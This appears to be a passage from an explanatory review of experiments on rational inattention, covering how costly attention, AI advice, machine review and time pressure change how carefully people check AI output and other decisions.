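| Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz | Partly | Yes |

Dean compares some of these on the two experiments together, using a score that penalises extra parameters, where lower is better. The Shannon cost scores 1,689, neighbourhoods with Shannon entropy 738, and neighbourhoods with generalised entropy 421. However, the richer costs have been fitted to very few kinds of task, and an attention cost estimated from a task with coloured balls shouldn't be expected to apply to other tasks.

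### Differences between people

A single cost of attention may not describe everybody. In Dean and Neligh's prize experiment, some participants were close to 50% accurate at both the lowest and the highest prize, others were close to 100% at both, and others improved a great deal. Dewan and Neligh studied these differences more closely by offering each person 100 different prizes for judging the number of dots. More than 85% of participants behaved in a way that fits some cost of attention, but only just over half became noticeably more accurate as the prize rose.

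Among those who did respond, an entropy-based cost best described about two thirds. A fixed cost, which produces two levels of accuracy with a sudden jump between them, best described about a quarter. Suppose someone is right 30% of the time after a glance and 80% of the time after a proper count, and would give up 30 points to avoid the effort of counting. Counting raises their chance of winning by 50 percentage points, so they will count only when the prize is above 60 points. If a manager raised the prize from 20 to 50 points, this person's accuracy would stay at 30%, but a further rise to 70 would increase it to 80%.

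### Attention outside the ball experiments

There is less evidence from ordinary life, but Dean and Neligh cite a field experiment by Bartoš and colleagues (2016) that supports rational inattention in hiring and housing. As Dean explains the theory, an employer or landlord forms a first impression from the group an applicant's name suggests, then decides how closely to read the application. Reading is most useful when the first impression leaves the decision in doubt.

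The theory therefore predicts that an employer who rejects most applicants will pay less attention to those from a group they think less of, since those applicants seem unlikely to succeed anyway. It predicts that a landlord who accepts most applicants will pay more attention to that group, looking for reasons to refuse. In both cases, the group should do worse than it would under equal attention. The same logic would apply to an overseer who divides their reading between a trusted AI and a distrusted one.

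Other experiments suggest that people misjudge how much attention they will manage to pay. Bronchetti, Kessler and colleagues (2023), in *Is Attention Produced Optimally*, measured demand for aids to attention, such as reminders and planning prompts. Demand rose when accuracy was worth more, but in every experiment it rose less than it should have if people understood their own attention correctly. Experience and feedback did not necessarily fix this. An overseer could therefore respond sensibly to the stakes while reading and still undervalue a tool that would make reading easier.

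### What changes for AI output

Telling overseers that flaws matter more will probably help, but less than the Shannon cost implies. In the ball task, the implied λ rose by a factor of about 1.8 each time the prize doubled. If the same were true of the overseer who accepts 63% of flawed changes when λ is 5, doubling all the payoffs would lower that share to about 54%, rather than to 16% as with a constant λ.

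The improvement would also be uneven. If double charging and lost payments do equal harm, the experiments suggest that the overseer will still catch more of whichever is easier to see, and the polygon results suggest that higher stakes may widen the difference. Subtle flaws can therefore get through even when everyone knows they are serious. If reading for longer doesn't reveal a flaw, just as looking for longer doesn't reveal the size of an angle, the overseer needs a tool that does, such as a test that runs the code.

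These conclusions extrapolate a long way from an experiment with coloured balls. Dean and Neligh's participants knew the prior exactly, knew that the answer was on the screen, and needed no expertise to find it. They made the same simple judgement up to 200 times in a session, with no text to interpret and no adviser trying to sound convincing. The stakes were also tiny. Only one question in each session counted for payment, so a right answer was worth about 19 cents on average for the top prize and one cent for the lowest. Reviewers who could lose their jobs over a mistake might respond more strongly.

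Of these experiments, the equation task is the most like checking an AI's work, because participants had to find errors in written statements and could verify each one. They answered 83% of the questions correctly for the small prize and about the same share when the prize was 19 times as large.

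## Whether AI advice adds to a person's own checking or replaces it

The participants in these experiments had no adviser. If an AI gives its verdict first, the person starts from a different belief and may then check less, more, or not at all. Whether the final decision improves depends on how the information in the advice compares with what the person would have learned from the checking it replaces.

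### Accurate but incomplete advice

*Human and Machine* (Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt, 2024) adds a machine to the rational inattention model in which a person's effort is proportional to the information they take in, using Shannon's measure. The state is either good or bad, and a correct decision is worth 1 in both cases. The machine examines part of the evidence and reports a result, which the person takes in without effort. In the main version, an unfavourable result proves that the state is bad, but a favourable one only makes the good state more likely.

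An automated test of code fits this description. Suppose half of an AI agent's changes are sound and λ is 0.5 per nat. The test fails three quarters of the flawed changes and none of the sound ones, so 80% of the changes that pass are sound. The formulas of Boyacı and colleagues then give these results:

| | Without the test | With the test |
|---|---|---|
| Right decisions | 88% | 93% |
| Flawed changes accepted, share of all changes | 6.0% | 6.7% |
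| Sound changes rejected, share of all changes | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| Information read per change (nats) | 0.33 | 0.08 |

The test makes the overseer more accurate, mostly because they reject fewer sound changes, but they also accept slightly more flawed ones. They would accept 12% of flawed changes without the test, but they accept 53% of the flawed changes that the test misses, because a change that has passed looks fairly safe and they read it less.

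Boyacı and colleagues prove that overall accuracy never falls in this model, even if the machine's result is unreliable. Accuracy also doesn't fall when a third state is added, provided a right decision is equally valuable in all three.

Advice can also make people work harder. Suppose only 10% of changes are sound. With λ at 0.5, the overseer rejects everything unread. If passing a test raises a change's chance of being sound to 50%, the changes that pass become worth reading. According to *Human and Machine*, this happens when the reader is most constrained, for instance by time pressure or multitasking. A higher λ widens the range of beliefs at which the reader decides without reading, so more cases become worth reading only because of the machine's result. In the paper's proofs, effort can rise only if a favourable result leaves the reader less sure of the answer than before.

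### Why advice is safe with two states

Chen and colleagues ask when this reassuring result about accuracy holds in general. Let $G(\mu)$ be the gross payoff of a reader who starts from belief $\mu$ and then checks as much as is best for their own net payoff. Advice moves the reader from the prior to one of several new beliefs. Weighted by how often each occurs, the new beliefs must average out to the prior. If $\mu_y$ is the belief after message $y$, the advice changes the gross payoff by

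$$\sum_y P(y)\,G(\mu_y)-G(\mu),\qquad\text{where}\quad \sum_y P(y)\,\mu_y=\mu$$

Whether advice can lower the gross payoff therefore depends on the shape of $G$. A function is *convex* if a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. If $G$ is convex, the average of its values at the new beliefs is at least its value at the prior, so no advice can lower the gross payoff. If $G$ is not convex, there are two beliefs whose average payoff is lower than the payoff at a belief between them. An AI whose message moves the reader from that middle belief to one of the two will make decisions worse.

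With two states, $G$ is always convex. For example, if the overseer who gains 1 from accepting sound work and loses 9 from accepting flawed work never read, their payoff would fall steadily to zero as the flaw rate rose to 10%. Above that rate, they would reject everything and earn zero. The graph of this payoff is convex, with a single bend at 10%. When λ is 5, any reading leaves the overseer at a flaw probability of either 3.5% or 21%, so for flaw rates between those two values the gross payoff follows a straight line from 0.65 down to 0. Replacing the bend with this line leaves the graph convex.

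The same argument holds for any number of options, any payoffs and any posterior-separable cost. But it rules out only a fall in the gross payoff, so more flaws may still get through, as in the automated test example.

### A three-state case in which advice does harm

When there are three possible states, a person may be checking for several things at once, and advice about one can lead them to stop checking for the others. This happens in Chen and colleagues' treatment example, where the gross payoff falls while the net payoff rises.

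A clinician must decide whether to treat a patient. Not treating is worth 0. Treating is worth 3 if the illness is severe, 1 if it is mild, and −3 if the patient has a condition that makes the treatment harmful. The prior is 10% severe, 30% mild and 60% harmful. The clinician can run tests at a Shannon cost, with λ equal to 1 per nat.

Treating everyone would lose 1.2 per patient on average, so a clinician who couldn't test would treat nobody. But testing is worthwhile, and the weighted logit rule gives the treatment rates in the third column below. The AI then identifies every severe case with certainty, but cannot tell the other two kinds of patient apart.

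| Patient's condition | Payoff from treating | Treated without AI | Treated with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe (10%) | 3 | 86% | 100% |
| Mild (30%) | 1 | 44% | 0% |
| Treatment harmful (60%) | −3 | 1.4% | 0% |
| **Gross payoff** | | **0.364** | **0.300** |
| **Net payoff** | | **0.120** | **0.300** |

When the AI reports that a case is not severe, the clinician believes there is a one-in-three chance that it is mild and a two-in-three chance that treatment would do harm. For treatment, the priced-attention model's condition for inactive options gives $\tfrac13e^{1}+\tfrac23e^{-3}$, or about 0.94. Because this is below 1, testing is not worthwhile, and the clinician neither tests nor treats.

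With the advice, the clinician treats every severe patient, which adds 0.043 to the gross payoff, and avoids harmful treatment, which adds 0.026. But the clinician no longer treats any mild patients, which loses 0.133. Without the advice, the clinician tested partly to find severe cases, and those tests also found many of the mild ones. Once the AI has identified the severe cases, finding the mild ones doesn't justify the effort of testing.

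$G$ is not convex here. It is 3 when the clinician knows that the case is severe and 0 when they know that it isn't, so its average is 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.300, which is below its value of 0.364 at the prior.

The AI saves the clinician 0.244 in testing. Advice never lowers the net payoff under a Shannon cost, but Chen and colleagues also give an example with a different posterior-separable cost in which advice lowers both payoffs.

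The harm comes from advice that is good enough to stop the clinician from testing but not good enough to replace the tests. An AI that identified every patient's condition would raise the gross payoff to 0.600. Chen and colleagues show that whenever some signal does harm, advice can be made steadily more informative in a way that first lowers the gross payoff and then raises it. A company might conclude that such an AI was useless if it tested only an early version, or miss the harm done by intermediate versions if it tested only the final one.

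The same problem could arise in reviewing AI-written code. Suppose an engineer reads changes mainly to find security holes, and finds ordinary bugs along the way. If a scanner reliably detected security holes, the engineer might stop reading the changes and miss the bugs.

### Attention drawn to a low-stakes category

Advice can also harm a reader who keeps checking, by changing what they check for. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a person who sorts cases into four categories. Three are high-stakes, each with a prior of 12.7% and a payoff of 30 for a correct label. The fourth is routine, with a prior of 62% and a payoff of only 5. Each nat of information the person takes in subtracts λ = 100 from their payoff, which is so much that their labels are only slightly better than guesses.

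Without an AI, the person never uses the routine label, even though most cases are routine, because a 62% chance of earning 5 is worth less than a 12.7% chance of earning 30. The person divides their answers among the three high-stakes labels and gets 40% of the high-stakes cases right, compared with 33% from guessing.

The AI then separates the cases into two groups. In the larger group, which contains 80% of cases, the probability that a case is routine rises to 70% and the probability of each high-stakes category falls to 10%. In the smaller group, the probability of routine falls to 30% and that of each high-stakes category rises to 23.3%. The person treats the smaller group as before, but starts using the routine label in the larger group, where they apply it 85% of the time.

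| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| High-stakes cases labelled correctly | 40% | 19% |
| Routine cases labelled correctly | 0% | 77% |
| Gross payoff | 4.594 | 4.567 |
| Net payoff | 4.192 | 4.349 |

The gross payoff falls by less than 1%, but the person now labels fewer than half as many high-stakes cases correctly as before. In the larger group, continuing to ignore the routine label would have given them a gross payoff of 3.63 per case instead of 3.59, but at an attention cost of 0.32 per case instead of 0.09. The person prefers the lower gross payoff because the extra attention cost would exceed the gain.

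Chen and colleagues derive a test for problems of this kind. Let $w_i$ be the value of a correct label in category $i$, and let $E_i=e^{w_i/\lambda}$. When category $k$ joins a set $J$ of active categories, the slope of the gross payoff changes by

$$\Delta=\frac{w_kE_k}{E_k-1}-\frac{\sum_{i\in J} w_iE_i/(E_i-1)^2}{1+\sum_{i\in J}1/(E_i-1)}$$

The first term is the new category's contribution, and the second is the loss from spreading attention more thinly over the categories already active. If $\Delta$ is negative for any category that could join in this way, some AI signal lowers the gross payoff. In the example, $\Delta$ is 102.5 − 103.7, or about −1.1. If a correct routine label were worth more than about 7, $\Delta$ would be positive and no advice could lower the gross payoff.

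When all categories have equal stakes, $\Delta$ is never negative, however many categories there are. With unequal stakes, this kind of harm can occur only if there are at least four categories. It is therefore mainly a risk when an AI sorts a mixed stream of cases, for instance by marking most code changes as probably cosmetic.

### Advice that is easier to understand

The discussion so far has assumed that the reader understands the AI's message without effort. Chen and colleagues also let the reader choose how closely to attend to the message, with a separate penalty for each nat of information taken from it. One might expect clearer advice, which has a lower penalty per nat, to lead to better decisions.

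In the treatment example, the AI's message can replace the clinician's own testing. If the message takes more effort per nat of information to absorb than testing does, the clinician ignores it, tests the patient directly and earns a gross payoff of 0.364. If the message takes no effort to understand, the clinician reads it, stops testing and earns 0.300.

Advice that is moderately hard to understand can combine the disadvantages of clear advice and very hard advice. In another numerical example, the reader takes in enough of the advice to be discouraged from further checking, but less than if it were perfectly clear. The reader goes back to checking only when the advice becomes even harder to understand.

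Chen and colleagues prove that obscure advice can be better than clear advice, but they don't show that such cases are common, and clear advice would do no harm with two states or with equal stakes. But a user's report that an AI's explanations save time is weak evidence that the user's decisions have improved. Chen and colleagues recommend that organisations also record how much follow-up testing, searching and verification people do after getting the advice.

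### Experiments that measure checking

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky's *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) recorded this kind of follow-up in an online fact-checking experiment. In July 2024, 1,501 people in the United States each judged 30 statements based on Wikipedia as true or false. They earned 35 cents for each correct answer, and greater accuracy raised their chance of winning another $20. Each statement came with a link to a Google search and a probability that it was true, which the researchers took from OpenAI's GPT-4o and adjusted to match the actual frequencies.

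The researchers measured effort by how long participants took, whether they clicked the link, and whether they said they had used an outside source. People took about 40% less time when the AI rated a statement as certainly true than when it gave even odds. This may be partly because statements that are easy for the AI are also easy for people.

A second stage, in September 2024, removed that problem. Participants judged some statements with the AI's probability and others knowing only that 65% of all the statements were true. With the AI's probability, average time fell from 48.3 to 44.6 seconds, the share of statements for which people clicked the link fell from 42% to 37%, and reported use of outside sources fell from 69% to 63%. The reductions were largest where the AI was confident:

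| AI's probability that the statement is true | Change in time taken (seconds) | Change in accuracy of the person's own information (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Below 25% | −4.4 | −2.7 |
| 25% to 75% | −1.0 | +0.2 |
| Above 75% | −7.0 | −0.3 |
| All statements | −3.7 | −0.1 |

The priced-attention model predicts this pattern. The last column shows an estimate of how often people would have been right from their own information alone. Only the drop in the first row is statistically significant. The estimate is reliable only if the three measures capture every relevant change in effort, so it would not account for people who spent just as long on a statement but thought less about it.

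The AI therefore replaced some of people's own checking but contributed more than that checking would have. Accuracy was 72.3% with the AI's probability and 68.9% without it. Agarwal and colleagues also plotted people's accuracy against the probability they saw, which gives an empirical version of Chen and colleagues' function $G$. The curve was approximately convex, as it should be for an optimal reader when there are two possible states.

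The participants did not make the best use of the AI's advice, however. Whenever the AI's probability was below 33% or above 69%, they would have been right more often if they had copied it. They did better than the AI only when it was unsure. When its probability was 50%, they were right 62% of the time. Accuracy rose to 74.9% when the AI decided the cases it was confident about and people decided the rest after seeing its probability. It was almost the same, 74.7%, when people decided those remaining cases without seeing the probability.

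Agarwal and colleagues trace these mistakes mainly to overconfidence. Of the statements that first-stage participants called definitely false, 29% were true. Correcting people's excessive trust in their own information would have raised accuracy by an estimated 1.7 percentage points, while correcting their distrust of the AI would have added only 0.1. Professionals may make different mistakes. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) find that radiologists give AI predictions too little weight and also neglect the overlap between those predictions and their own information. They also find that the predictions do not improve radiologists' performance on average.

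In other tasks, AI advice may replace much more of a person's own checking. Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Dell'Acqua in which more precise AI assessments reduced effort by nearly 40%, and people made better decisions with a less precise AI. If a task has only two states, Chen and colleagues' theorem rules out better decisions with a less precise AI for an optimal reader who has a posterior-separable cost and wants only to be right. Finding them in such a task would therefore suggest either a different kind of attention cost or misuse of the advice.

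A person's checking can add less when the AI is more accurate. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, classifies 86.4% of the statements correctly when it can search the web. If people responded to its probabilities as they did to GPT-4o's, they would be right 83.0% of the time. People would do better than Sol on the 14% of statements where its confidence is lowest, but having people classify those statements would raise overall accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points.

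### When the free information arrives

Agarwal and colleagues' participants always saw the AI's answer before they checked. Aycinena, Elbittar and colleagues varied the order in *Does Free Information Provision Crowd Out Costly Information Acquisition?* Their study had no AI adviser, and they measured how much information people bought, not how long they spent thinking.

Participants guessed whether a jar was red or blue. Each jar held 100 balls, 60 of its own colour and 40 of the other. Everyone received four free random draws from the jar and could buy up to five more, at a price that changed from round to round. A correct guess earned 1,000 units of experimental money and a wrong one 300, minus the price of any extra draws. Depending on the treatment, people decided how many draws to buy after seeing all four free ones, after seeing two, or before seeing any. The experiment had 72 participants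 at a university in Guatemala and 84 at one in the United States.

A small amount of information is worthless if it can't change the decision. Suppose a participant has seen all four free draws, three red and one blue. The probability that the jar is red is 9 in 13, or 69%. Two more blue draws would only produce a tie, so buying draws is useless unless the participant buys at least three. Now suppose the participant has seen two red draws and knows that two more free ones are coming. The probability of red is again 69%, but a single extra draw could now matter, because it would break the tie if both remaining free draws were blue.

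The promise of free information should therefore make people buy more information in this case, and it did. In the comparison between treatments, 53.5% of people bought at least one draw when more free ones were coming, compared with 34.5% when none were. When the same people faced both situations, the shares were 40.8% and 31.3%. The effect on the number of draws bought was weaker. As the theory also predicted, the extra purchases did not make guesses more accurate.

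When the draws so far favoured neither colour, the effect was reversed. A single draw is then useful by itself, and participants who expected more free draws bought fewer themselves, so the promise of free draws replaced some of their own effort. Even so, participants with all four free draws still to come guessed more accurately than those who had already seen two of each colour and expected no more.

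These results suggest that showing an AI's verdict first will discourage a reader from making a quick check if the verdict leaves them leaning clearly one way. If the reader knows that the verdict will come later, a quick check may still affect the decision, but only if the verdict is weak enough for the reader's own findings to matter. In the experiment, free and purchased draws were equally reliable. In the earlier example, the reader is right 75% of the time and should always defer to an AI that is right 90% of the time. That reader has no reason to check, whichever comes first, unless the check can also show when the AI is likely to be wrong.

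In every situation, participants also bought more information than the theory predicted, a common result in such experiments. People may therefore check more than a model of optimal attention implies, even when advice changes how much they check in the direction the model predicts.

### Umpires whose decisions a machine may overturn

A machine can also review a decision after a person has made it. Knowing that it may correct their mistakes could make the person careless, because being right matters less if the machine will fix a wrong decision. It could also make them more careful if being corrected is embarrassing. Two studies of sports officials examine such reviews, but both record only decisions, so they can only infer attention from the pattern of errors.

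Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2026), in *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction*, study professional tennis before and after 2006, when players gained the right to challenge line calls. When a player challenges a call, a camera system called Hawk-Eye shows where the ball landed, and a wrong call is publicly reversed. The researchers combined Hawk-Eye's records with lists of challenges to reconstruct the umpires' original calls in 698 men's matches, 109 of them from before the change.

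When their calls could be reviewed, umpires called more close balls "in". For balls that landed up to 20 mm outside the line, the rate of mistaken "in" calls rose by 8.6 percentage points, from about 25%. For balls up to 20 mm inside the line, the rate of mistaken "out" calls fell by 4.1 percentage points. Almog and colleagues suggest that umpires shifted this way because the rules make mistaken "out" calls harder to correct. Overturning a mistaken "in" call usually settles the point. But a mistaken "out" call has stopped play, so the umpire must decide whether to award the point or replay it, and the players may dispute that decision too. Within matches, umpires also became less likely to repeat the kind of mistake a challenge had just exposed.

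Umpires' accuracy did not clearly change under review. Within 100 mm of the line, their error rate was 1.1 percentage points lower, with a standard error of 0.8. There is no sign here that umpires as a group relied on the machine to catch their mistakes. They could not have relied on it completely, because players did not challenge every wrong call. Review corrected 34% of the mistaken "in" calls and 22% of the mistaken "out" calls.

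The effect varied by type of shot. The error rate fell by an estimated 2.3 percentage points for shots other than serves, but rose by 7.3 points, from about 32%, for serves that landed within 20 mm of the line. Serves are much faster, and Almog and colleagues suggest that paying more attention helps more with slower shots. Similarly, in the laboratory, greater effort improved how well people counted dots but not how well they judged angles.

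Tournaments did not adopt Hawk-Eye at random. When Almog and colleagues restrict the comparison to events observed both with and without review, the shift between the two kinds of error is about 30% smaller and no longer statistically significant.

Baseball provides a larger and more recent case. In 2026, Major League Baseball let players challenge an umpire's call on whether a pitch was a "strike" (inside the strike zone) or a "ball" (outside it). *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) analyses 4.1 million such calls from 2015 to August 2026 and 8,447 challenges, 54% of which succeeded.

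Their method separates where umpires draw the line from how consistently they apply it. If $d$ is a pitch's distance inside the edge of a fixed reference zone, the basic model of the umpire's call is

$$P(\text{strike})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(d+\alpha)/\sigma}}$$

The parameter $\alpha$ is the position of the umpire's own boundary, and $\sigma$ describes how gradually calls change from balls to strikes around it. An umpire who watched less carefully would tend to call similar pitches differently, which would raise $\sigma$. This makes $\sigma$ a better indicator of attention than overall accuracy, which also depends on $\alpha$.

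In 2026, the umpires' boundary moved towards the machine's zone more than the trend from earlier seasons predicted, while their consistency mostly stayed on trend. After a successful challenge, umpires adjusted their calls near the same edge of the zone, but the change did not consistently last into the next game. As in tennis, officials changed which calls they made, with no general sign that they were paying less attention.

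Lee and colleagues caution that the league redefined the strike zone at the same time as it introduced challenges. Umpires may have moved their boundary because of the new definition, the prospect of review, or both. All the umpires also came under the new system at once, so there is no group without review to compare them with.

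## What people take in from AI output when time is short

An AI adviser usually gives more than the simple verdict of the machines that review umpires' calls. It gives a recommendation, and perhaps a statement of confidence, an explanation and some sources. A reader in a hurry can't use all of it. If readers weigh the effort of reading against its benefit, they should use whichever part settles the decision with the least effort, and read more when the stakes rise. If their capacity for attention is fixed, they should take in less as time runs short, whatever the stakes. If their attention follows whatever stands out, length and fluency are likely to sway them even when neither is related to whether the answer is right.

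### Explanations that make checking easier

Several experiments before 2022 found that people accepted wrong AI answers just as often whether or not the AI explained them. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues suspected that checking the explanations took about as much effort as doing the tasks. In one of those experiments, an AI estimated the calories in a photograph of a meal and explained its answer with an estimate for each ingredient, but anyone checking the total still had to guess at the ingredients.

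The researchers tested this idea with mazes, in five studies with 731 participants. Participants saw an AI's suggestion and then had to say which of four possible exits was the real one. The researchers wrote the suggestions themselves and made 80% of them correct, close to the 83.5% that people had achieved alone in pilot tests. Some participants also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze, and this route went through a wall if the suggestion was wrong. They could check the suggestion by following the route and looking for a crossed wall, while participants who saw only the suggestion had to solve the maze to check it.

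The researchers measured *over-reliance*, the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted. Someone who guessed at random would accept 25% of them.

| What changed | Size of maze | Participants | Over-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger maze, no explanation | 10 × 10 to 25 × 25 | 85 | Rose |
| Highlighted route added | 10 × 10 and 25 × 25 | 170 | No clear change |
| Highlighted route added | 50 × 50 | 170 | Fell |
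| Highlighted route instead of written directions | 25 × 25 | 170 | Fell |
| Highlighted route instead of written directions | 50 × 50 | 170 | Fell |
| Bonus raised from 1 cent to 50 cents per correct maze | 50 × 50 | 114 | Fell |

People who received written directions, a list of steps such as "left, up, right", accepted about as many wrong suggestions as people who received no explanation. In a small exploratory test, 15 people saw a route that changed colour where it crossed a wall, and none of them accepted a wrong suggestion.

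The effect of the bonus is evidence against the idea that people have a fixed capacity for attention on each maze, and against the idea that they defer to machines whatever the incentives. The amounts are small. If a fifth of suggestions are wrong and a check always finds the right exit, checking adds 10 cents to the expected payment per maze at the higher bonus and 0.2 cents at the lower one. Participants earned $4 for about 20 minutes, so at that rate checking is worth 30 seconds of work at the higher bonus and less than one second at the lower one.

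Another study measured the price of effort almost directly. Participants chose whether to solve mazes with only the AI's suggestion, for 100 credits each, or with an explanation as well, for fewer credits. The researchers adjusted the lower reward after each choice until the participant found the two options about equally good. On 25 × 25 mazes, people gave up about 19 credits more per maze, or roughly 2 cents, for a highlighted route than for written directions.

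These results support the idea that people weigh effort against reward, but they don't fit the Shannon cost. In a maze of any size, the overseer must judge whether the suggestion is right, and four suggestions in five are. The initial uncertainty is the same, so under a Shannon cost, resolving it should take the same effort. The highlighted route and the written directions also describe the same path. The effort needed to take in information evidently depends on its form, just as it is harder to tell 51 red balls from 50 than to tell 60 from 50.

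Vasconcelos and colleagues predicted that highlighting routes would reduce over-reliance on AI in 25 × 25 mazes, but the estimated reduction was too uncertain to count as a difference. They suggest that these mazes were not hard enough. But a theory that people weigh effort against benefit can explain almost any result this way unless someone measures the effort independently. The explanations were also unusually helpful, because every wrong answer had a visible fault where the route crossed a wall. A language model's fluent paragraph about why its code is correct may contain no such visible fault.

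### Advice under a deadline

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) gave people logic puzzles in which they prescribed medicines to imaginary aliens by applying a list of rules to the symptoms. A simulated AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20% of the time, and a wrong one 20% of the time. In the main experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, some of them with timers on the screen. One timer showed a recommended maximum of 60 seconds per puzzle, but people could exceed it.

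| | Accuracy without timers | Accuracy with timers | Seconds per puzzle without timers | Seconds per puzzle with timers | Over-reliance without timers | Over-reliance with timers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 0.66 | 0.51 | 86 | 44 | – | – |
| Advice shown first | 0.77 | 0.74 | 76 | 41 | 41% | 59% |
| Advice shown after the person's own answer | 0.79 | 0.76 | 79 | 55 | 36% | 44% |

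The accuracy score gives half credit for the inferior medicine, and over-reliance includes accepting it. The rise from 41% to 59% is statistically significant.

Much of this extra reliance may have been sensible. The AI alone would have scored 0.70. People working alone scored about the same without a timer but much worse with one, so they had good reason to defer to the AI more when they were in a hurry. Those who saw the advice first nearly halved their time per puzzle, and their accuracy was only 0.03 lower.

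Neither these experiments nor the maze studies measured in bits how much people absorbed, but the choices allow a rough estimate of how much participants learned about whether each recommendation was the best one. If we assume, for example, that participants accepted a recommendation 95% of the time when it was the best one, those who saw the advice first learned at least 0.27 bits per puzzle without timers and 0.15 bits with them. Divided by the time spent, both come to about 0.0036 bits per second.

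This is what we would expect if readers process information at a fixed rate and have less time. But the estimated rate is sensitive to how many of the best recommendations participants accepted. If they accepted 90%, the rate was somewhat lower with timers than without, and if they accepted all of them, it was somewhat higher. Readers who weigh the effort of paying attention against its benefit would also learn less per puzzle if the timers made each second more valuable to them.

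An earlier experiment by Swaroop and colleagues points to habit as well. Its 159 participants worked in four five-minute blocks, alternately with and without timers. Over-reliance on advice shown first was 51% without timers and 56% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. After working with timers, people kept up much the same pace without them. They may simply have learned to solve the puzzles faster. But if they were still hurrying out of habit, they were not adjusting their attention to the circumstances. An overseer who gets used to skimming during a busy week might likewise keep skimming afterwards.

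People who over-relied on the AI's advice in the first half of a session tended to do so in the second half too. In an exploratory analysis of the hard puzzles under time pressure, these people scored 55% when they saw the advice first and 70% when they had to answer before seeing it.

### Experts with ten seconds

Professionals may respond differently from paid volunteers solving puzzles. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. They first worked alone and then, at least two weeks later, repeated the task with an estimate from an image-analysis AI. For half the images, they had only ten seconds per image. Their unaided estimates were off by an average of 13.6 percentage points without the time limit and 15.3 with it.

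The countdown also made them rely more on the AI. In a statistical model of their final answers, the weight on the AI's estimate rose from 0.41 to 0.48, and the weight on their own earlier estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50. The researchers treat this as a stronger *anchoring effect*, in which people are pulled towards a number they have just seen.

However, under Bayes' rule, people should also give more weight to the AI when their own judgement becomes less reliable. The typical unaided error rose by 13%, so the precision of the experts' own estimates fell by about a fifth. If the experts' errors are independent of the AI's, and the experts initially gave the AI the right weight, that weight should have risen from 42% to 48%. It rose to 49%. Some of the shift may be a statistical artefact, because an estimate made in ten seconds is a poorer record of what the expert thinks, and this alone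 would lower the measured weight on the expert's own estimate.

The experts did less well at telling when the AI was wrong. The AI was very accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest. Experts also moved towards its worse estimates, though by less than towards its better ones. They followed the AI from the correct side of a clinically important threshold to the wrong side in 19 of 280 cases with the countdown and 19 of 280 without it. In those cases, their average error was 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without, but there were too few cases to establish that time pressure made such mistakes worse.

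### Ten minutes or thirty

Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, studied a longer task than judging a puzzle or an image, which takes only a minute or so. They asked 393 people to act as city councillors and decide whether to accept a polluting company's settlement offer, using seven documents of varying relevance and reliability. Participants had either 10 or 30 minutes to write an essay justifying their decision. They had access to a chatbot with all the documents at the beginning, throughout, at the end, or not at all. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model that is now well out of date.

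Essays earned points mainly for valid arguments, with extra points for citing and evaluating the documents, and lost points for errors and repetition. Afterwards, participants summarised as many of the seven documents as they could remember.

| When the chatbot was available | Essay score after 10 minutes | Essay score after 30 minutes | Documents recalled after 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First third of the time | 3.8 | 4.5 | 2.2 |
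| Throughout | 3.5 | 4.7 | 2.0 |
| Final third of the time | 1.9 | 5.8 | 2.6 |
| Never | 2.8 | 5.8 | 3.0 |

Given 10 minutes, people who had the chatbot from the start wrote better essays than people who got it only at the end, but given 30 minutes, they wrote worse ones. This reversal is statistically significant, though no single difference between essay scores at 30 minutes is. The difference in recall between people who always had the chatbot and people who never had it is also significant.

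The chatbot gave people more arguments than they used in their essays. In the 30-minute version, its answers to people with constant access contained an average of 6.7 valid arguments, while their essays contained 4.4 from all sources. In the 10-minute version, the averages were 3.5 and 3.3. People who had three times as long therefore received nearly twice as many arguments from the chatbot but included only about one more in their essays.

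With 30 minutes, people with constant access to a chatbot also opened fewer of the original documents while writing, an average of 2.4 compared with 3.6 for those without a chatbot. They correctly judged the trustworthiness of 34% of the documents, compared with 44% for those without. Direct copying was rare, and many participants used the chatbot only to summarise or clarify the documents, not to hand over the decision.

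A shortage of time can't explain the 30-minute results. Everyone had to stay until the time ran out, so reading less didn't let anyone leave early. They could still save effort, and because a good essay paid the same as a bad one, rational inattention predicts that many would do so.

But that view does not easily explain why people who started with the chatbot wrote essays with fewer arguments. Suppose someone keeps looking for arguments until the next one is not worth the effort. If a chatbot supplies the first few, that person can stop searching sooner, but should not end up with fewer in total. People who had the chatbot for the first 10 minutes averaged 4.6 arguments, compared with 5.3 for those who had it for the last 10, although both groups had 20 minutes alone with the documents.

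If that difference is real, anchoring is a more natural explanation. People may have settled on the issues in the chatbot's first answers and stopped looking for others. But Chen and colleagues' treatment example shows that advice can also lead an optimal reader to a worse decision when there are several things to find out, so the difference is not conclusive evidence of bias.

People who worked alone first seem to have used the chatbot to look for what they had missed. After 30 minutes, their essays had an average gap of 3.4 between the number of arguments for the settlement and the number against, compared with 4.4 for people who never had the chatbot.

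### Length, stated confidence and citations

A reader with too little time to check an answer can still notice how long it is and how sure it sounds. In experiments reported in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Smyth, 2024), people judged how likely a language model's answers to multiple-choice and short-answer questions were to be right. They overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with the model's ordinary explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate.

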